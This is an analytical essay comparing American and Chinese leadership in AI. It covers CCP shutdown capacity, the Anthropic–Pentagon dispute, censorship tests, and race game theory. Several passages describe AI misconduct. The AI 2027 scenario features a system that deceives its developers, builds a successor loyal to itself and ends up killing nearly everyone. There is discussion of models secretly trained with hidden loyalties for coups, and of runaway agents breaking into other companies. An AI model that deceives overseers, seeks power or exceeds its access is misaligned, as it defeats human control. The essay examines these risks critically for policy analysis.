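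The available evidence favors American laboratories on misuse, but only slightly on control. It favors them on control because they publish more about their tests and because OpenAI let outsiders investigate its worst failure and publish the findings. This openness is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that American laboratories have fewer failures. The advantage could also change quickly, because a Chinese laboratory could copy published safety methods as easily as any other published research, and an American one could stop publishing.

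### Whether the Party would stop a dangerous system sooner

Some people argue that the Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power could make it safer for China to lead than the United States. The argument draws on a 2025 interview, Patel's *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, with Victor Shih, who studies Chinese politics at the University of California, San Diego. According to Shih, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology, said in a speech at Davos that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were.

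Shih thinks Ding meant that the Party fears someone, at home or abroad, will use AI to undermine it, and so wants a way to stop everything. He expects the Party to put people in government agencies and companies whose job is to do that. He is "all but certain" that one person or a team at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut everything down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

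A government that sees any independent power as a threat would have a strong motive to shut down an AI that was trying to gain power, and would not need to win a lawsuit or persuade shareholders first. An American company would lose revenue by shutting down its best model, and its managers might disagree about whether the danger was real.

But when the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what would make the DeepSeek team shut a model down, Shih gave the example of AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Staff who watch for forbidden content might easily miss a model that wrote loyal answers while deceiving its engineers or copying itself to another data center. The Party might also be slow to suspect a system that seemed to be strengthening its rule. Moreover, a developer cannot shut down an open-weight model that thousands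 of other people are already running.

Leaders can also stop a dangerous system only if they hear about the danger. China's record on this is poor. In 2003 officials in Beijing hid the number of SARS cases until a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. Less than three weeks later the government locked down the city of 11 million people. The authorities could act forcefully once they decided to, but they had lost time by punishing people who reported the problem.

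Shih's other remarks in the interview help explain why this happens. He says officials no longer dare to disagree with Xi Jinping on policy, because Xi may purge anyone who drags his feet. Asked about the failures of China's Zero-COVID policy, he says the Party often makes bad decisions because it puts keeping power ahead of other goals, including saving lives. He says Xi personally wants to win the technological competition with the United States. An engineer who found signs of deception in China's best model would have to report that a project Xi cared about had gone wrong.

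American companies hide or delay bad news too, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. But Americans have more ways to get bad news past a reluctant manager. Employees can go to the press or to Congress, foreign parliaments can question executives in public, and outside researchers can publish what they find. These channels are slow and can't switch off a model, but they make it harder for a company to ignore a known problem for long.

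Shih's argument therefore gives good reason to expect China's leaders to act hard and fast against a danger they have recognized, especially a political one, but little reason to expect them to recognize a deceptive AI early. If the warning signs of loss of control are subtle and engineers see them first, the freedom to report bad news probably matters more than the power to act on it. China's ability to act quickly could be an advantage if the signs are obvious, as they would be in a large attack.

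### How a leader could still lose control

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, shows how an American lead could end in loss of control. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that stays ahead of its Chinese rival. According to Rodriguez, who later interviewed Kokotajlo, over a million people read the scenario within weeks, including Vice President JD Vance.

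OpenBrain has its AI systems do more and more of its AI research. China steals one of the models and is then only a few months behind. OpenBrain's newest system then turns out to have goals of its own, and researchers find evidence that it has been lying to them. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system, and the story splits into two endings at that point.

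In one ending of AI 2027, the committee overseeing OpenBrain, a fictional American company, keeps developing its AI system because China is so close behind. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to OpenBrain. The successor gradually wins the trust of the government and the military, and the United States loses control while it is still ahead of China. China's AI is also misaligned. The two systems arrange what looks like a peace agreement between their countries, and AI later kills nearly everyone.

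In the other ending, the committee restricts the suspect system and brings in outside researchers. They build new models whose reasoning people can read and check, and the United States keeps control of its AI. China's system is still misaligned, so the American one has to bargain with it. This ending also leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

The same country leads in both endings, but one turns out much worse because the leader doesn't use its lead to check and repair its own system. A six-month lead gives a developer up to six months for this work, but it does nothing for control if the developer uses the time to build an even more powerful system. Theft would shrink the available time further. Security experts at leading laboratories have told Kokotajlo that China has probably infiltrated the laboratories already, and that stronger protection would slow their work.

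The scenario is a story, and its authors chose each step. It assumes an intelligence explosion that measurements don't yet show, and an AI that can deceive its developers for months while doing most of their research. The better ending also assumes that researchers can find a good solution in a few months. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that "we haven't solved the alignment problem". If the solution takes ten years, even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be too short, and a careful leader would have to stop and persuade its rivals to stop too.

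## Whether national institutions and values shape what AI does

If the builders do control their system, the last of the five steps has two parts. The country's institutions have to control the builders, and they have to use the resulting power differently from the rival's institutions. A dispute between Anthropic and the US military in 2026 tested the first part in public. The second part is harder to test, because no country yet has AI that could replace its police or soldiers.

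### What each government can make its companies do

Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a chatbot or other AI service that could influence public opinion. The agency had registered 346 services by March 2025. Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that the rules also require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". A laboratory that uses a model only in its own research doesn't need to register it, so registration gives the state little control over AI that builds other AI.

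The Party also has less formal tools, such as Party committees inside companies and small state shareholdings that carry special rights. Its treatment of Ant Group, a payments company, shows how much power it has over companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped Ant from selling shares worth more than $34 billion, and Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months. Ant then reorganized as the regulators wanted.

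The US government has no general licensing system for AI, but it can decide what AI to buy and on what terms. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can also make companies prioritize defense orders, but it is unclear whether he could use the law to demand a model without its developer's restrictions. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

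California has gone further than Washington in imposing binding rules. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, very little for companies with billions in revenue. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

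On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement ("super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI in general). They promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, and outside audits. In December they made two more voluntary commitments, to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have a committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

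Binding federal rules may follow. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's AI task force, says Americans want the government to be the "cop on the beat". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force is considering whether to legally require labs to report security breaches. Its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic earlier in the year.

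### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations over its terms of use, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

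On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential. After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

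Anthropic sued the government under two different laws, and the rulings differed. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, which it wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

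In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates that changed its behavior, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

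Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

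Joel Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) makes the best argument for the government. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. Anthropic itself says that elected governments should set the rules for AI. It replied to the Pentagon that existing law does not address the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Both points are reasonable, but they are arguments for Congress to act. A contract is a poor substitute for a law because the next company may sign a different one.

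The contract was also weaker than the public argument suggested. According to the order, Anthropic could not technically enforce its two limits or directly see how the military used Claude. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If the department honored the contract, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of those uses, but it did not stop the military from using another company's model for them.

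Both governments punished a company after one of its leaders criticized official policy, but Anthropic was able to contest its punishment. It sued within days of receiving formal notice, kept criticizing the government, and won in one court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting it from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Nothing like this happened in Ant's case. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. A government that believed it was close to winning a race for superintelligence would probably claim a similar emergency, and judges might defer to it again.

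### Repression with fewer people

Anthropic's argument that Chinese leadership in AI would be worse relies heavily on the idea that AI could replace the people who carry out repression. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 59 people. At that ratio, China would need about 24 million employees and informers.

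AI could do much of this work cheaply. If a small model could process a million words or word fragments for 10 cents, a government could read 10,000 of them a day from each of 1.4 billion people for about $1.4 million a day, or roughly $500 million a year. That covers only the reading, and someone would still have to decide what to do about the people the system flagged. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, that would be 1.4 million people.

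Human enforcers can also refuse orders. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the East German security forces that had gathered to stop them held back. A month later the Berlin Wall opened. Refusal doesn't always work, however. In Beijing earlier that year, General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters, but other commanders obeyed and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Still, a ruler who has to persuade thousands of soldiers risks their refusal, and obedient machines would remove that risk.

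Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, is the best-documented case of AI being used for repression. Anthropic points to the facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications there. Leaked government documents that journalists published in 2019 show how the police used such data. In one week of June 2017, a computer system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training.

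Given these numbers, the Chinese state would almost certainly use better AI for repression. Technology made the enforcers more effective, but people still made the arrests and guarded the camps, and the regional government had hired tens of thousands of new police.

Xinjiang is also weaker evidence that being first matters than it appears. China built that system with 2017 technology, before modern chatbots existed. An American lead of a year or two would not have prevented it, and China will probably get the AI it needs for more thorough repression at home whether it leads or follows. A Chinese lead would matter more to people outside China, if Beijing used it to coerce other countries or to help friendly governments suppress dissent. Drexel says that Chinese "smart city" systems, with surveillance built in, are already spreading in poorer countries. These exports don't depend on having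 the best model either, though better models would make the systems more powerful.

### How a small group could take over a democracy

The same change could remove a protection that democracies depend on. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who want to seize power illegally have always needed others to cooperate, especially soldiers and officials. If AI could do those jobs, a head of state or the leaders of an AI company could manage without them. The authors describe three ways this could happen:

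- A president or prime minister replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law.
- Someone inside a laboratory secretly trains a model to serve them, and the model keeps that loyalty as the government and army adopt it. Later models could inherit it, since AI would help build them.
- A few people get sole use of a much better system, and use it to plan a coup, hack the military or manipulate the public.

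Davidson and his co-authors think established democracies would be vulnerable too. They recommend that developers check models for hidden loyalties, that militaries use AI from several suppliers and train it to obey the law, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful systems. Their argument is theoretical, and it assumes AI that can do most of what soldiers and officials do, which present systems can't. But anyone who thinks such AI would remove the limits on Chinese repression has to accept that it would weaken American safeguards too, because both claims depend on AI being able to replace soldiers and officials.

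The Pentagon dispute shows how this argument applies in practice. A soldier has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. If an army buys AI for "all lawful uses" and the AI simply obeys, the officials giving the orders also judge whether those orders are lawful. During the dispute, in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the New York Times that constitutional protections depend on people who would disobey illegal orders, and that fully autonomous weapons might leave no such people in place.

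The United States still starts from a better position. Its courts, Congress, 50 state governments and free press would all have to fail or act too late before the government could escape accountability, while in China one party already controls the army and the courts. American control of powerful AI therefore offers a real chance of accountable rule, and a much better one than Chinese control. The size of that difference depends on how well American institutions can constrain the government when it needs fewer people to carry out its orders.

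### People who live in neither country

About four fifths of the world's people live outside both the United States and China and can't vote in American elections. This can leave them less protected. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, for example, protected only "Americans" from mass surveillance and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. American law has also long given foreigners abroad much less protection from American surveillance than it gives citizens.

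People in other countries have some influence on American companies that they lack with Chinese ones. The Australian parliament questioned OpenAI's executives about its runaway agents, and reporters could publish the executives' answers. Allies can bargain with the US government over bases, chip machinery and trade. But this influence depends on American companies and officials choosing to respond, and it would shrink if AI made the United States less dependent on its allies. A Kenyan or a Brazilian could reasonably favor an American lead because a democracy would probably treat foreigners better than an authoritarian state would, though their case is less certain than an American's.

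### How values get into a model

A model first picks up political assumptions from its training data. If most of the text about an event comes from one country's newspapers, the model will tend to describe it as those newspapers do. Developers then adjust its behavior by rewarding some answers over others. The people who write the rules for these rewards can make a model refuse a question, take a side or give several views.

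Chinese regulators test how models respond to political questions. Under a 2024 technical document from the TC260 standards committee, developers must not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes calls to overthrow the socialist system. Developers must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from the first set and no more than 5 percent of a sample from the second. Because the second set includes questions about China's political system and history, a developer can't pass by training the model to avoid politics altogether and must instead train it to give acceptable answers.

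American companies mostly write their own principles for their AI. An early version of Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, though Drexel thinks the document is meant to evoke the US Constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If training made that refusal reliable, it would partly replace the protection that comes from soldiers refusing orders to fire. But the constitution covers Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic says in it that some specialized models don't fully fit it, so a military version might not refuse.

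The US government also tries to shape the political content of AI. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, as part of a campaign against "woke AI". The order is narrower than the Chinese rules, which apply to every AI service offered to the public. Owners can have as much influence as governments. That same month, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects.

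### What tests of political content have found

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and more often wrong. They also censored more than the American models when the questions were in English, so Chinese-language training data can't fully explain the difference. Deliberate training or filtering probably accounts for much of it.

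In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl, Alexander Rogiers and colleagues had 17 models describe about 4,000 political figures in English and Chinese, then had each model rate how favorable its own description was. This reveals attitudes that might not show up if someone asked a model for its opinion. Western models were on average more favorable to people associated with liberal democratic values. But the same model also tended to be less favorable to critics of China when it answered in Chinese, and the American models differed clearly from one another.

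CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. It did not test for misleading narratives that favor the US government, so the result does not show whether American models have a bias of their own.

All three studies support the claim that a model's country of origin affects what it says about politics. The effect is strongest on subjects that the Chinese state censors, which are a small part of what people use AI for. Retraining can partly reverse it. Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 answered questions that the original refused. Anyone with enough skill could do the same with a model whose weights are available, but not with a closed model.

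None of the studies can show what a transformative system would do if a government controlled it. A model with liberal opinions could still analyze a police database if its operator had trained it to follow orders. The political content of models affects what hundreds of millions of users read and believe much more than it affects how an army or a police force uses AI.

### What the internet's origin did and did not decide

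Drexel argues that a technology doesn't keep the values of the country that invented it, and his example is the internet. American engineers designed it to be open and hard for any central authority to control, but China turned its part of the network into a tool for censorship and surveillance. The Great Firewall blocks foreign sites, and domestic companies police their own users. American companies helped by selling equipment and expertise. Drexel concludes that the United States can't rely on technical superiority to spread its values, and he wants the US government to decide what democratic AI should look like and promote it deliberately.

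The example is strong evidence that an American invention won't liberalize China. It also fits the evidence from Xinjiang that a state in control of its own territory can adapt foreign technology to its own purposes, even if it gets the technology years later.

But AI differs from the internet in ways that weaken the comparison. Internet protocols carry any message equally well, while a model is trained to give some answers and refuse others, so it can carry more of its makers' values. The United States also let the internet spread, whereas an AI developer can keep a frontier model private or serve it only from its own data centers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A foreign government then can't take the model apart and retrain it, though this control lasts only until that government has an equally good model of its own. And American companies did have a large influence on how people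 outside China used the internet, because billions of them joined American platforms and had to follow those companies' rules about speech.

The internet's American origin did not determine how China used the technology at home, but that origin did have a considerable effect in countries that didn't build their own alternatives. The same may be true of AI.

### Whether it would matter who held a superintelligence

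In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander considers a singularity in which AI produces thousands of years of technical progress in a few years and someone stays in control of it. He thinks it would matter surprisingly little whether that person was Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg, because there would be so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over how to divide it. He also thinks Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no such fear. Any ruler who was "not actively a sadist" could let people enjoy the results.

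Alexander admits that his argument depends heavily on this condition, and adds that the ruler must be willing to take good advice from the AI. He believes all three men would meet this standard. Some disputes would remain, such as who may have children and how many, but he would accept having the Chinese legislature, the US Constitution or Meta's corporate charter settle them.

Scarcity and insecurity do cause a great deal of cruelty, but rulers who are neither sadistic nor afraid of losing power also do terrible harm. Mao Zedong was secure in power when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to make China rich. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed, partly because officials were afraid to tell him that the harvests had failed. A superintelligence could have warned him, but he would have had to ask it and believe the answer, and he purged the defense minister who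 did warn him.

Some repression also comes from belief. A ruler who thinks a religion is false or a minority should assimilate may still think so when he is perfectly safe. Abundance wouldn't help people whose ruler forbade what they most wanted to do. And if nobody could ever remove the ruler, everyone would depend on his successors being decent too, or on him staying decent for as long as technology could keep him alive.

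The period before the ruler is secure could be worse. While his AI was still gaining its powers, rivals at home and abroad would have strong reasons to stop him, so he would have reason to fear them. Alexander's own account of the camps implies that repression is most likely during this period.

His claim also applies only if AI produces a singularity, which he is skeptical will happen, and he says he cares a lot about how much power Xi and American leaders have today. If AI instead transforms the economy over a few decades, people will still compete for wealth and territory, governments will still fear revolts, and it will matter a good deal which institutions control the technology. Alexander has a stronger case for the narrower claim that replacing one of these rulers with another would not justify seriously reducing humanity's chance of survival. Someone can agree with that and still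 strongly prefer to live under a government that voters can remove.

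## What trying to be first does to the outcome

A country that tries to be first can raise the risk of disaster for everyone. Its laboratories may skip tests to save time, its rival may speed up in response, and a rival that expects to lose may attack the leader's project. But a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and still finish first. Two simple mathematical models help show when each effect is stronger.

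### A race between teams that can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

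A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e measures its hostility to the winner. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by Δ. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is s, the follower would get just under s − Δ by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. It therefore stays behind as long as

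s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader picks the highest safety level that keeps the follower from overtaking. That level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

| Lead Δ | Hostility e | Leader's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a lead of 0.3, halving the hostility lowers the risk of disaster from 70 to 40 percent. Doubling the lead has the same effect, because the risk depends only on the ratio of lead to hostility. The model therefore supports both a longer American lead, which Anthropic wants, and better relations with China. But the two aims can conflict. If a policy such as tighter export controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 and the hostility from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk would rise from 40 to 50 percent.

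In this model, Δ is the gap between the best team and the next best, regardless of nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in mid-2026, so an American lead of several months over China would not by itself give either company room for caution. They would have more room for it if they minded losing to each other much less than losing to China, but the model uses the same e for every pair of teams.

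Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can be applied to two teams with e = 1 whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 67 percent if each team knows only its own capability, or if both teams know both capabilities. A team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, or when it is leading and knows its rival is close.

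The number of teams also affects the risk. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, five teams face an 80 percent risk, while two face 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. But a merged American project would also concentrate power in fewer hands.

The percentages come from invented inputs, so they aren't forecasts. The model also rests on the assumptions that the first AI settles everything and that precautions always slow a team down. In practice, a laboratory whose AI agents break into other companies can lose more time than proper testing would have taken.

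### Whether two countries would choose to race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a race is under way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, models when two countries would start one. Each country chooses either a normal pace or a faster pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The outcome is worth A to the country that develops AGI first and B to the other. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as war, misuse and loss of control. When only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half.

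By accelerating alone, a country gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

on average, and loses c. The table shows one country's payoffs when A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, which makes the gain 12.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 70 | 70 |
| Only this country accelerates | 72 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 48 | 38 |

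When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both end up with 60 when they could have had 70 by holding back. When c is 20, neither wants to accelerate first. But a country that thinks its rival has already accelerated will follow, because it gets 50 by accelerating and 38 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Restraint can last in it, but only if each side trusts the other to hold back.

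The gain from accelerating alone is always less than half of A − B, the benefit of coming first instead of second. So if both governments believed their own expected loss from the danger would be more than half of A − B, neither would have a reason to start. A small chance of a very large loss could be enough. In the example, an extra 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that a country counts as a loss of 1,000 adds 20 to its expected loss.

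Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again while AGI has not arrived. In each round there is a probability p that it still doesn't arrive, and the countries earn something from their AI in the meantime. Call those earnings C when both keep the normal pace and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to stick to one pace, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

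In the example with c = 10, the expression in square brackets is 2. C then has to exceed F by only about 0.22 if p is 0.9, but by 2 if p is 0.5. Restraint becomes harder as AGI seems closer. If each country can see what the other is doing, it can also keep the normal pace until its rival accelerates, then accelerate permanently. This threat works if AGI is far enough away and mutual restraint has a higher payoff per round than mutual acceleration.

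The model leaves out a lot, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. It has only two players, who share the same information and view of the risks. It doesn't allow for a country that gains by coming second, or for one that cares more about using AI than inventing it, as China may. The cost c is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Perhaps the least realistic assumption for the United States is that the government sets the pace, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly set it themselves. An agreement between the two governments would change little unless each could bind its own companies.

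### Losing, fighting and losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous because the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of the superintelligence.

The chance of losing is on its own a weak argument against racing, because a country that doesn't race can also fall behind. The argument is stronger if racing leads a rival to race when it would otherwise have held back. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could have this effect on China. The RAND model gives this fear some support, because a country in the model always does better to accelerate once its rival has.

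Tests of what an AI can do are less precise than counts of planes or missiles, so two governments might go to war because each believed it would win. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Its leaders would have less time to decide and far more data to read, some of it perhaps planted to deceive them. Rendall and colleagues think Taiwan is an especially dangerous case, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it. Powerful AI would bring much of this danger even without a race, but a race would give governments less time to work out rules for handling it.

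A race makes loss of control more likely by taking time and people away from alignment research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and joint safety work harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. In the 2013 model, these officials would have an e close to 1.

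When many groups act separately, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects probably lack the chips to compete at the frontier, so the number of developers that matter is much smaller for now.

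### Attacking the leader's project

A follower that can't catch up might try to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his two co-authors expect any serious attempt at dominance through AI to provoke sabotage. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim would retaliate. Rivals have a motive for sabotage whether or not the builder can control its system, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. If the builder keeps control, it could threaten its rivals, and if it loses control, the AI could threaten everyone.

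Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that sabotage would be fairly easy. The largest data centers are too big, and give off too much heat, to hide underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to agree on a scale of responses, beginning with mild disruption, and to say which activities would provoke a response. Their main example of such an activity is research in which many AI systems design the next generation without people.

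Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues point out that a country loses its program whether it gives in or saboteurs destroy it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good argument that sabotage could delay a project, but a less convincing one that the threat would deter a government, because one that expected to win everything might accept the delay.

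Timing is another problem. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Even with that much time, a rival would have to know when the research began, and a government acting on poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this risk but attribute it to the race, and they think agreed rules would reduce it.

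Rendall and colleagues give several reasons a preventive attack may not happen. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Bombing data centers in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it had clear evidence that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

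The possibility of sabotage weakens the case for a large lead. In the 2013 model, a larger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one, because the follower can respond only by cutting corners. If the follower can also attack, a larger lead gives it more reason to do so, because it has less hope of catching up. A leader would also face conflicting advice about security, since Anthropic wants laboratories protected against theft, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting a project too heavily could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

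### Spending a lead on caution

Anthropic answers that a company whose rivals are far behind can take more time to test its models. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, likewise argues that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment, then oversee an international safety system from a position of strength. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also favors a longer American lead because it would give the country more time to manage the risks.

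Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack while the United States built superintelligence, and would then either accept American terms or lose a war that caused an acceptable amount of damage. He also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. These are serious objections to his plan for running the world afterwards, but they are weaker against the simpler claim that a company six months ahead can delay a release by two months and still be first.

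A leader can also give up some of its lead by sharing what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If an American laboratory found a reliable way to control powerful systems, China would have strong reason to adopt it. But some alignment methods may also make models more useful, and a company might not want to share those.

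Scott Alexander argues instead, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), that safety rules cost too little to affect who wins. He estimates the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. A large company might pay $25 million for the same work, while training GPT-6 would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Testing would therefore cost at most about a thousandth as much as training. People at AI laboratories told him that 1 percent was more realistic, counting staff, complexity and delay.

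Alexander adds another 1 percent for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. He thinks the United States has ten times China's compute. If rules made training 2 percent more expensive, an American company could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large.

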